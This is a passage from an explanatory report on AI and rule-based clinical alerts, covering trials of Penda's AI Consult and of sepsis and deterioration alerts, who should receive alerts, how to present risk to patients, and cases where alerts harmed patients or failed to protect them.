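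The red warnings had little effect at first. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with a red warning unresolved, or "left in red". In the first weeks, this was 35 to 40 percent in both groups. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the rest. The share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check also fell, from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the problems.

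Clinicians can also clear a red warning by writing a fuller note, because the model uses only the record. The reviewers also saw only the record, so better notes could account for some of the improvement. Ranking clinicians by their unresolved warnings gives them a reason to obey a red warning that is wrong. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

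The colours were informative but far from reliable. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits left in red, 54 percent of those left in yellow and 34 percent of those left in green. A clinician who takes a green tick as approval of the treatment would therefore be wrong about a third of the time. Error rates for the choice of tests were about 30 percent whatever the colour.

A randomised trial followed at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports the results. The researchers called patients after 3 and 14 days, so the main result did not depend on the clinicians' notes. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics,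 the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

As in the earlier study, the tool improved what clinicians wrote. A panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to judge the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes as good when clinicians had AI Consult. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72 percent. Because so few of the warnings were bad, this is mainly evidence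 that clinicians neglected good advice, even when it came in a window they had to acknowledge.

A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. In the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the software issued several red warnings recommending oxygen. The death occurred in the first weeks, when the warnings did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but neither study was large enough to rule out rare harms.

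### Choosing how strong the wording should be

Persuasive wording makes clinicians act on a model's advice whether the advice is good or bad. Whether such wording is worthwhile depends on how often the advice could correct a clinician's mistake and how often it could cause one.

In the CORA experiment, when a citation seemed supportive, doctors adopted correct advice 43 percentage points more often, but they also gave up correct answers 57 points more often. As a rough estimate, if the whole difference came from how persuasive the advice looked, and both kinds of change mattered equally, persuasive advice would do more good than harm as long as correctable mistakes outnumbered right answers at risk by more than about four to three. The experiment had 171 correctable mistakes and 48 right answers at risk, so the benefit would have far exceeded the harm.

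A model that is accurate overall can still be usually wrong for one group of patients, such as the over-80s in the Jabbour experiment or the African-American and Muslim men in the Adam experiment. Firm wording can then lead clinicians to repeat the same error across that group. A hospital should therefore check a model's accuracy in each major group of patients before letting it recommend actions.

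The cost of following bad advice matters too, just as it does for false alarms: an unneeded oxygen reading takes a nurse a minute, but unneeded antibiotics can harm the patient. This suggests using firm wording for checks and descriptive wording for diagnoses and treatments. For the man recovering from surgery, the message could read:

> Sepsis risk 18% in the next 24 hours. Pulse and white cells may be due to surgery.
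>
> No lactate result today. Order lactate / Not needed

The doctor gets a specific next step, but the decision about antibiotics stays open until there is better evidence. Nobody appears to have tested this combination against an outright recommendation. A fair trial should include cases where the model is wrong, because a trial with only good advice would favour the most forceful wording.

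## Who should receive an alert, and what should happen next?

A correct prediction helps a patient only if it reaches someone who notices it, has the authority to act and knows what to do. Suppose the score of the man recovering from bowel surgery crosses the hospital's threshold at two in the morning. If the alert goes to his surgeon, who is asleep, it may go unread until the morning round. His nurse can repeat his pulse and blood pressure at once, but usually can't order antibiotics. The rapid response team, which goes to deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital, can examine him and start treatment, but its members have never met him and may not know that his pulse has been fast since the operation.

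If the recipient sees 70 percent of correct alerts in time and gets treatment started for half of those, only 35 of every 100 correct alerts lead to treatment. Making the model more accurate does not change how often the recipient sees a correct alert in time or gets treatment started.

| Recipient | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | Knows the patient and can order tests and treatment | Often away from the bedside, with many other patients |
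| Bedside nurse | Sees the patient and opens the chart often | Usually has to persuade a doctor to order treatment |
| Pharmacist | Can judge doses, interactions and substitutes | Rarely examines the patient and often needs the prescriber's agreement |
| Remote monitoring nurse | Can study the chart and filter out false alarms before they reach the ward | Can't examine the patient and depends on staff who can |
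| Rapid response team | Can examine the patient and start urgent treatment | Doesn't know the patient and covers many wards |

Pharmacists are better placed to handle drug alerts, where prescribers often accept their advice, than alerts about a patient who is getting worse.

### Choosing the recipient

In UC San Diego Health's two emergency departments, nurses receive the alerts from COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) explains that a doctor there may have 15 to 20 patients and sees a pop-up only after opening the right chart, whereas nurses open charts all the time. The nurse decides whether to involve the doctor. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month, closed only about 6 percent without answering, and chose "Will Notify MD Immediately"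 in more than half of cases.

Alerts to treating doctors can work too. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Software analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group.

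At Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California, remote nurses review each alert from a deterioration model and contact the hospital's rapid response staff if the patient seems to need help. Ward staff therefore hear only about the alerts that pass this review. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who set off an alert with similar patients at hospitals where the system was not yet running. The risk of death within 30 days was 16 percent lower with the system (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 22 percent).

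These hospitals used different models for different patients, so ranking their results wouldn't identify the best recipient. Doing so would take a trial that randomly assigns the same alerts to different recipients, and no such trial appears to exist.

### Response teams at RWJBarnabas

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, chose to send alerts to its rapid response teams rather than to the treating doctor or bedside nurse. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee expected this to reduce administrative work and prevent delays. When a patient's score on the Epic Deterioration Index reaches 60 out of 100, the team receives a text message with the main reason for the alert.

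The group tested the system at its main hospital in 2023, found it too sensitive, and adjusted it. The group then tried the system at three more hospitals, whose response teams had different mixes of staff, before extending it to the rest in 2024.

Thomas Nahass and colleagues published an evaluation in NEJM AI in 2026 that covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results.

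| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Response team activated | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18 percent lower. The unadjusted drop was 24 percent, so part of it probably came from treating patients who were less ill. If the true effect is 18 percent, the death rate would have fallen from 23.1 to about 19.8 percent, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

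The comparison is between two periods, so anything else that changed between them could also have affected deaths. RWJBarnabas trained its staff as part of the programme, and Becker's reports that the group was still completing its move to Epic's EHR when the alerts went live. The programme could also have changed which patients counted as high-risk. If trained nurses record vital signs more often, the software has more chances to catch a brief abnormal reading, and patients who are less ill can reach 60. The death rate among high-risk patients would then fall even if care had not improved. Deaths in hospital can also fall because more dying patients go home or to a hospice.

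The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Team activations rose by about 12 per 100 high-risk patients, and deaths fell by about 3 per 100 after adjustment. If the extra activations explained the whole benefit, roughly one in four of them must have saved a life. That seems too many, although teams may also have reached some patients sooner.

The researchers attribute the benefit to a combination of training, greater awareness, on-screen alerts and text messages to the teams. One of them, Stephen O'Mahony, credits "the partnership around the algorithm". The study reasonably supports the programme as a whole but can't show how much the score or the text messages contributed. A hospital that switches on the score without a team to respond should not expect the same result.

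Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Pennic treats this as proof that early evaluation prevents unnecessary transfers, but a shortage of intensive care beds could produce the same figures.

A smaller British study found a similar pattern with a simpler system that sent abnormal vital signs to a response team. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, report that notifications rose from 405 to 524, while deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1 percent) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5 percent). However, this study also compared two periods.

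### Better designs for deterioration alerts

Stanford used the same Epic index but alerted both the nurse and the doctor when a patient's score reached 65. The two then met briefly and worked through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated this on four general medicine units from January 2021 to November 2022, using regression discontinuity.

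The method works because patients who score 64 and 66 are nearly alike, but only those who score 66 set off an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert is the most likely cause. The researchers counted response team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. At the threshold, the share of patients with any of these was about 10 percentage points lower with the alert (confidence interval about 1 to 20 points).

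This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of two periods, but it applies only to patients near the threshold. The choice of outcome also matters. Stanford counted a response team call as a sign that the patient had got worse, but RWJBarnabas wanted more calls, so its increase in calls would count against its programme by Stanford's measure.

The best evidence on deterioration alerts comes from a trial that randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. Its model, CONCERN, analyses nurses' record-keeping, because a worried nurse tends to check on a patient more often and write more notes. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital on units with CONCERN and 0.95 percent on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. CONCERN may also solve part of the routing problem, because it brings a nurse's concern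 to doctors' attention without the nurse having to persuade each of them.

### Three studies of sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts have been studied more, but the best-known studies were designed to answer different questions. TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts a clinician to open a page in the EHR and confirm or reject the suspicion of sepsis. Adams and colleagues reported its results in Nature Medicine in 2022. The COMPOSER model alerts nurses in San Diego. SCREEN, the largest of the three studies, was a randomised trial in Saudi Arabia that Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*.

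| | TREWS | COMPOSER | SCREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Five American hospitals | Two American emergency departments | Wards in five Saudi hospitals |
| Patients | 6,877 with sepsis | 6,217 with sepsis | 60,055 admissions |
| Comparison | Alerts confirmed within three hours or not | After the alert or before it | Wards with visible or hidden alerts |
| Deaths in hospital | 3.3 points lower after adjustment | 9.5%, against a forecast of 11.4% | 3.2% against 3.1%; 15% lower risk after adjustment |
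| Main source of bias | Clear cases are easier to confirm | The result depends on the forecast | The pandemic changed the patients during the trial |

Every patient in the TREWS comparison had set off an alert, so the study measured the value of a prompt response rather than of having the system. Patients with obvious sepsis are easier to confirm and treat, while those with confusing symptoms may wait longer and die more often for reasons other than the delay. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the groups, but records seldom show how puzzling a patient seemed at the time.

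COMPOSER's result depends on an estimate of what would have happened without it. Before the alert, 10.3 percent of patients with sepsis died. A statistical model based on earlier trends and patient characteristics forecast a rise to 11.4 percent, but the actual figure was 9.5 percent. Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived in five months. Using the earlier death rate instead of the forecast would lower that estimate to about nine. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

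The number of patients who met the sepsis definition also rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. As with Epic's second sepsis model, alerts that prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics can cause milder cases to meet the definition, which could lower the death rate without preventing any deaths. This explanation is less likely, however, because patients in both periods were about equally ill when sepsis began. Winter infections may account for the extra cases.

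Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses chose to notify a doctor. For a typical 80-year-old man, the modelled time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse notified a doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse selected "No Infection Suspected". Some of that gap must reflect the nurses' judgement, since patients who look infected get antibiotics sooner with or without an alert.

SCREEN used a simple rule instead of a trained model. The rule triggered an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it. The software hid the alerts on all 45 wards at first, then began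 showing them on five more wards about every two months, in random order.

This arrangement, called a stepped-wedge trial, lets every ward receive the alerts eventually. But most patients without visible alerts were admitted early in the trial, and most patients with them later, during the pandemic. Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8 percent of patients in the alert group had COVID at admission, compared with 5.2 percent of the others. The crude death rates were almost equal. The 15 percent reduction appears only after adjusting for time and other differences, so it is credible only if that adjustment was right.

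The alerts changed care. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4 percent received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see it, compared with 6.8 percent when they could not. After adjustment, the odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20 percent higher in the alert group, and the odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, were 30 percent higher. Either increase could be a harm from more aggressive treatment or another effect of the change in patients.

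Reviews of sepsis alerts in emergency departments reach different conclusions about deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts. The earlier review *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* found no high-quality study that showed a difference in deaths. In that review, the effect of alerts was also hard to separate from that of the response teams and order sets introduced with them.

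There is better evidence that alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai cluster-randomised trial in which 68 percent of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when the department used a model's alerts, compared with about 60 percent under standard care.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

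All of these programmes gave the recipient a task. If an alert comes without a task, the nurse may assume the doctor has seen it, and the doctor may assume the nurse will call if it matters. Sending the alert to more people can make this worse unless one of them is clearly responsible.

The protocol also has to deal with repeat alerts, because a patient who crosses the threshold often stays above it for hours. At Duke, software updates each patient's deterioration risk every 20 minutes and pages staff if it is too high. The software then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. This spares staff up to 17 repeat pages, but the software also won't page them if the patient gets much worse after two hours. Staff therefore still need ordinary bedside checks and a way to call for help themselves.

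For the man recovering from bowel surgery, a hospital might agree on these steps (the times are invented):

1. The alert goes to his nurse, who repeats his vital signs within 15 minutes.
2. If they are still abnormal, or if the nurse is worried, the nurse calls the doctor on duty.
3. The doctor examines him within 30 minutes and either orders a lactate test or records why he doesn't need one.
4. If nobody has recorded an examination after 45 minutes, the software pages the rapid response team.
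5. If the doctor finds no sign of sepsis, the software stays silent for six hours unless his score rises sharply.

The nurse filters out false alarms, and the fourth step protects the patient if the nurse or the doctor is busy. A patient whose blood pressure has collapsed can't wait 45 minutes, so a very high score should go straight to the team.

The hospital must also check that it has enough staff to respond to the alerts. If the team can assess 12 patients a night and the threshold produces 30 alerts, 18 patients will wait, and the team can't know which of them most need to be assessed. The hospital could raise the threshold, add staff or have remote nurses review the alerts first.

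### What managers see

Managers can use the EHR's log of alerts, answers and later orders to see where responses to alerts fail. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives response times for 31,591 TREWS alerts. Of every 100 alerts, clinicians evaluated 53 within an hour, 73 within three hours and 89 in all, and they confirmed sepsis in about 34. A manager who saw only the total evaluated would not know that 16 of the evaluations took more than three hours, by which time much of the benefit of an early warning may be gone.

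Response rates can be far lower. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites one large health system where staff acknowledged 13 percent of alerts from the Epic sepsis model in 2023. The commentary attributes this to alert fatigue, the work the alerts caused, and the model's errors.

A high acknowledgement rate does not prove that patients got better care. In SCREEN, on wards with visible alerts, nurses acknowledged the alert for 73 percent of patients who triggered one. Only 14 percent of the patients who triggered a visible alert had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10 percent when alerts were hidden. Some patients did not need the test, but a manager who tracked only acknowledgements would still think the alerts had changed care far more than they did.

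A useful display for managers would show the time from each alert to the first examination and the first treatment, broken down by ward and time of day. The hospital-wide median could be 20 minutes even if patients on one ward wait three hours at night. The display should also include patients who deteriorated without an alert, because a log of responses to alerts does not include them.

Override logs are most useful when managers link them to patient outcomes. If nurses often select "No Infection Suspected" and the patients turn out not to have sepsis, the nurses are right and the alert needs improving. If many of those patients develop sepsis, the nurses may need training or more time. Managers should consider both possibilities before they rank staff by override rate.

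### Putting risk to patients

Doctors sometimes show patients the screen when discussing a risk. The display should then give absolute risks, meaning how often an event happens, because a relative risk shows only the proportion by which one group's risk differs from another's. In SCREEN's adjusted results, for example, the alerts cut the risk of death by 15 percent, which sounds much more impressive than a fall from about 31 to 27 deaths in every 1,000 patients, though both are correct.

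Doctors can misread relative risks too. In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician admits to praising SCREEN on social media after looking at the relative reduction instead of the absolute one. The corrected account also wrongly gives a crude benefit of 0.1 percentage points, or one life per 1,000 patients. The crude death rate was slightly higher in the group with alerts.

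Experiments support the use of absolute risks. A 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues found that people perceive a benefit as larger, and find it more persuasive, when it is presented as a relative reduction rather than an absolute one. It also found that people understand test results better as natural frequencies (counts of people, such as "18 of 100") than as percentages. In a 1998 experiment by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer, 48 doctors estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test had the disease. They were right in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 percent when given natural frequencies.

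For the man recovering from surgery, the display could read:

> Of 100 patients with results like yours, about 18 develop sepsis in the next 24 hours. About 82 do not.

This gives the time period and both outcomes, so he is less likely to think only of the 18. A comparison of treatments should use the same number of people on each side, since "4 in 100" and "9 in 100" are easier to compare than "1 in 25" and "1 in 11". For the blood pressure example earlier, the display could read:

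> Blood pressure was controlled in 48 of 100 similar patients who kept the same treatment and in 60 of 100 who also took the new drug. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the drug may not explain the whole difference.

The second part is necessary because clear numbers can make a biased comparison more convincing. The experiments tested whether people understood written figures, so they don't show that patients who see such a screen during a visit make better decisions.

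Raw model scores shouldn't appear on a shared display, because a patient may mistake a score of 62 for a 62 percent chance of dying. After the programme began at RWJBarnabas, about 19 of every 100 patients whose scores reached the red range died in hospital.

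## When have alerts harmed patients or failed to protect them?

Patients have been harmed after clinicians dismissed a correct warning, after an alert delayed necessary care, and after software gave wrong advice or none at all. Alert fatigue can explain why a clinician dismisses a warning, but not why a rule never runs or a risk score is calculated from the wrong data.

### How one tablet became 38

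In July 2013, a 16-year-old called Pablo Garcia went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. According to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015), he had NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and bowel inflammation. A nurse gave him 38 and a half antibiotic tablets when he should have received one.

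The error came from a mix-up of units. According to EyeWorld, the order screen treated doses for children under 40 kilograms as milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but the prescriber meant plain milligrams. The software therefore multiplied the intended dose by the boy's weight, about 38.5 kilograms, so one tablet became 38.5 tablets.

A pop-up warned of the overdose when the prescriber entered the order. According to The Hospitalist, other safeguards flagged the dose again at later steps, and each time somebody decided to keep it. UCSF had chosen not to have the software grey out doses several times higher than the published maximum, so the order went through.

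The nurse scanned the medicine's barcode, and the computer confirmed the dose. A barcode scan checks that the medicine matches the order, so it could not show that the order was wrong. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician who wrote a book prompted by the case, later asked the nurse what she had been thinking. He recalls her answer in GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016): "I thought what a good kid he is to take all of these pills".

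Just after midnight on 27 July, the boy complained of numbness and tingling all over his body. Two hours later the tingling was worse. He then had a seizure but survived.

EyeWorld presents the case as an extreme example of alert fatigue. The Hospitalist also mentions fatigue, but attributes the repeated decisions to keep the dose to the staff's trust in the EHR, which is closer to automation bias. Each explanation may fit a different person. The prescriber had a long list of tasks and closed a correct warning, which fits fatigue. The nurse mistakenly trusted the computer when it indicated that the dose was right. An account written afterwards cannot show whether the prescriber would have read the warning if she had seen fewer alerts that week.

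In a 2015 interview with UCSF, Wachter described the digital system as "acting partly as the perpetrator rather than the savior". He also blamed the speed of hospitals' switch to digital. According to MDedge, he argued that most industries go digital over 10 or 20 years and fix problems as they arise, whereas federal money pushed American hospitals to do it much faster.

AHRQ PSNet describes a similar overdose of phenytoin, a drug that prevents seizures. The hospital's order screen set phenytoin to three times a day by default. A busy resident who did not know the system well prescribed 500 mg at that frequency and overrode the resulting dose alert. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode an alert too, and the patient's local pharmacy didn't question the prescription. The patient suffered temporary poisoning. The hospital then changed the default to once a day, which helps even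 when clinicians don't read the alert.

### Do overrides lead to injuries?

Individual cases can't show how often a dismissed warning leads to harm. A few studies have followed patients after overrides and compared the overrides that reviewers judged appropriate with those they judged inappropriate. The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* summarises one by Wong and colleagues (not the sepsis researchers of the same name). They counted adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a drug, including those they considered only possible.

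| Kind of alert | Events per 100 appropriate overrides | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |
| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Older patients | 0 | 11.1 |
| All | 2.7 | 16.5 |

Kidney alerts warn that a drug or dose may be unsafe for a patient whose kidneys clear it slowly. The rate of 30.8 may rest on very few cases, since four events in 13 overrides would produce it. Likewise, one event in nine overrides would produce the figure for older patients. The overall result is more reliable. In a statistical model, the odds of an adverse drug event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (95 percent confidence interval 4.6 to 7.7), and patients spent 2.25 days longer in intensive care.

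Suppose 80 of every 100 overrides are appropriate and 20 are not. At the overall rates, about two events would follow the 80 appropriate overrides and about three would follow the 20 inappropriate ones. A hospital that eliminated every inappropriate override would still see events after appropriate ones, because some patients need a risky drug.

The comparison also doesn't prove that the overrides caused the injuries. Inappropriate overrides may involve more dangerous drugs or sicker patients, and reviewers who see in the record that a patient was injured may judge the override more harshly. Still, the review cites three other studies that linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. Another study by Wong's team found 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides of dose alerts, compared with 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. A study of antibiotic prescriptions summarised by AHRQ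 PSNet found that overdoses often reached patients after doctors had overridden the alerts, and that some patients developed symptoms.

Alert fatigue may explain some inappropriate overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 such alerts over three years. Prescribers overrode 78 percent of them, and reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. Most prescribers received 20 alerts or fewer and overrode 70 percent on average, while the 40 who received more than 20 overrode 90.5 percent.

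Fatigue would produce that pattern, but so would expertise, if the doctors who get the most kidney alerts also know these drugs best. In the reviewers' judgement, overrides by the doctors who overrode most often were slightly less likely to be appropriate, which is weak evidence against expertise. Causation could also run the other way, since a doctor who keeps prescribing unsuitable drugs will keep getting alerts.

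### A hard stop that delayed treatment

A firm dose limit would probably have prevented the overdose at UCSF. But blocking an order can also do harm, as Brian Strom and colleagues found at the University of Pennsylvania in a trial published in 2010. They wanted to stop clinicians from combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and so raises the risk of bleeding.

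The trial involved 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. One group got an alert that came close to a hard stop when they ordered one of the two drugs for a patient already taking the other. The control group got the usual warning from a pharmacist. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

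The hard stop worked well by that measure. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs triggered 342 alerts. Clinicians responded as desired to 57.2 percent of the alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5 percent in the control group.

The university's review board, which protects research participants, ended the trial after six months. Four patients had waited up to three days for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

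Accounts differ on whether these patients were harmed. Penn Medicine said in its announcement that none were. But Strom told the Wall Street Journal that the alert "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. He may have counted the delay itself as harm, since a patient who goes without warfarin for three days is at risk of a clot even if none forms.

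The four delays in treatment came from a small number of alerts. If all 342 had been hard stops, one in every 86 would have delayed a needed treatment, and the true rate was higher because some of the alerts were in the control group. The 57.2 percent figure measures orders that clinicians withheld, not bleeds prevented, so it doesn't show whether the hard stop did more good than harm.

These delays occurred because the alert, which had a strong effect on clinicians, also applied to the rare patients who needed both drugs at once. Alert fatigue played no part in them.

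### More deaths after kidney-injury alerts

A correct alert that doctors are free to ignore can still fail to help patients. Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15 percent of hospital patients and causes no symptoms of its own, so doctors often miss it. Many hospitals, and England's entire health service, therefore introduced alerts for it before there was good evidence that the alerts helped.

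Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert for the condition on 6,030 adults at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. When a blood test indicated kidney injury, the EHR randomly assigned the patient to have a visible alert or a silent one. The visible alert popped up whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant opened the patient's chart. It let them add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of low-risk tests. Clinicians who responded that they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis did not see the alert for that patient again for 48 hours.

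The table gives outcomes within 14 days. The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death.

| | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six hospitals: main outcome | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals: main outcome | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals: death | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
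| Four teaching hospitals: death | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |

The alert did not help patients overall. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of the 379 patients with alerts died, about 27 more than expected from the death rate under usual care. In the teaching hospitals, about 27 fewer patients died than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Chance could also explain the extra deaths. Taken alone, a difference that large would arise by luck about three times in 1,000. But the researchers examined many outcomes and subgroups, and they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing that the results varied. A fairer test compared the alert's effect on deaths across the six hospitals without grouping them, and it gave a borderline P value of 0.05.

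Two other results make chance a somewhat less likely explanation. Two years before the trial, 8.6 percent of similar patients in the non-teaching hospitals had died, the same as under usual care in the trial, so the death rate in the usual-care group was not unusually low. When the team adjusted for differences in patients' health at the start, the relative risk of death fell from 1.82 to 1.58 but remained statistically significant.

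If the harm was real, its cause is unknown. A larger share of patients with alerts received intravenous fluids (38.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent under usual care), and too much fluid can be dangerous when the kidneys are failing. But neither the extra fluids nor medication, consultations with kidney specialists or the type of clinician who saw the alert accounted for the deaths in the team's analysis.

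Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the new pop-up caused harm through alert fatigue. If it had, the harm should have depended on how many other alerts clinicians were getting, such as those for sepsis and drug interactions, but it did not. This is evidence against fatigue, although a count of alerts is a crude measure of how tired clinicians are of them.

The remaining explanations are harder to test. The alert may have distracted clinicians from more urgent problems or prompted them to do something unnecessary, perhaps for fear of a lawsuit if they did nothing. Larger hospitals may also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch the resulting mistakes. Wilson and colleagues regard the extra deaths as a reason for more research and caution against blaming them on the lack of teaching.

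Other trials neither confirm nor rule out a link between alerts and deaths. In an earlier trial by Wilson's team at a different hospital, 7.7 percent of patients with alerts died, compared with 7.1 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that the same trial found more dialysis among surgical patients with alerts. Chen, Lee and colleagues pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024). Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and more dialysis.

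A more specific alert may be safer. Wilson's first alert showed only that the kidneys were injured. His next trial, with more than 5,000 patients, tested alerts that pointed to a drug doctors could stop, in people with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that doctors stopped more of these drugs and that one subgroup of patients did better. Presenting the results at a meeting, Wilson said such alerts can do this "without endangering patients".

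Clinicians often respond to alerts in the easiest way. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) studied warnings at Geneva's university hospitals about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors watched the patients more closely but seldom changed their treatment. Monitoring may be the right response if the drug is necessary, but a patient who needed a different drug would still have been at risk.

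### Seven years of doubtful heart-risk scores

QRISK2 is a British equation that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from pooled records, as the Pooled Cohort Equations do in the United States. British general practitioners (GPs) use the score to decide who should take a statin. Many calculated it inside SystmOne, an EHR made by TPP.

In April 2016, TPP found that SystmOne had been giving the calculator wrong information. The fault was in code mapping, the step that translates entries in a patient's record into the categories the equation uses, and not in the equation itself. If a diagnosis has one code in the record and the calculator looks for another, the software calculates the risk as though the patient did not have the disease. According to an official notice published by Pulse, a magazine for GPs, the errors occurred when the software filled in the calculator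 from the record or searched the records for patients at high risk. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right score.

Scores dating back to 2009 may have been wrong. On 29 April, GPs received lists of patients who might have missed out on a statin because their risk score was too low, or who might be taking one unnecessarily. Pulse reported that the first list covered only scores calculated since October 2015. GPs were told to stop using the tool, and TPP temporarily disabled it and corrected the fault. The regulator planned to look into why the tool had stayed in use after the problem was known.

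Estimates of the scale varied. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, said that the risk to patients was low and that only a "limited number" might be affected. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reported TPP's estimate of 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reported an MHRA estimate that the fault could have affected 35 percent of practices.

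A wrong risk score doesn't always harm the patient. An error that changes the risk from 4 to 5 percent, for example, would rarely change the treatment. But even when an error is serious, the harm is hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 people have a true ten-year risk of 12 percent, the software shows 8 percent, and doctors offer statins at 10 percent. About 120 of them will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. If statins would have prevented a quarter of these, 30 people will have had an avoidable heart attack or stroke, but doctors could not identify them.

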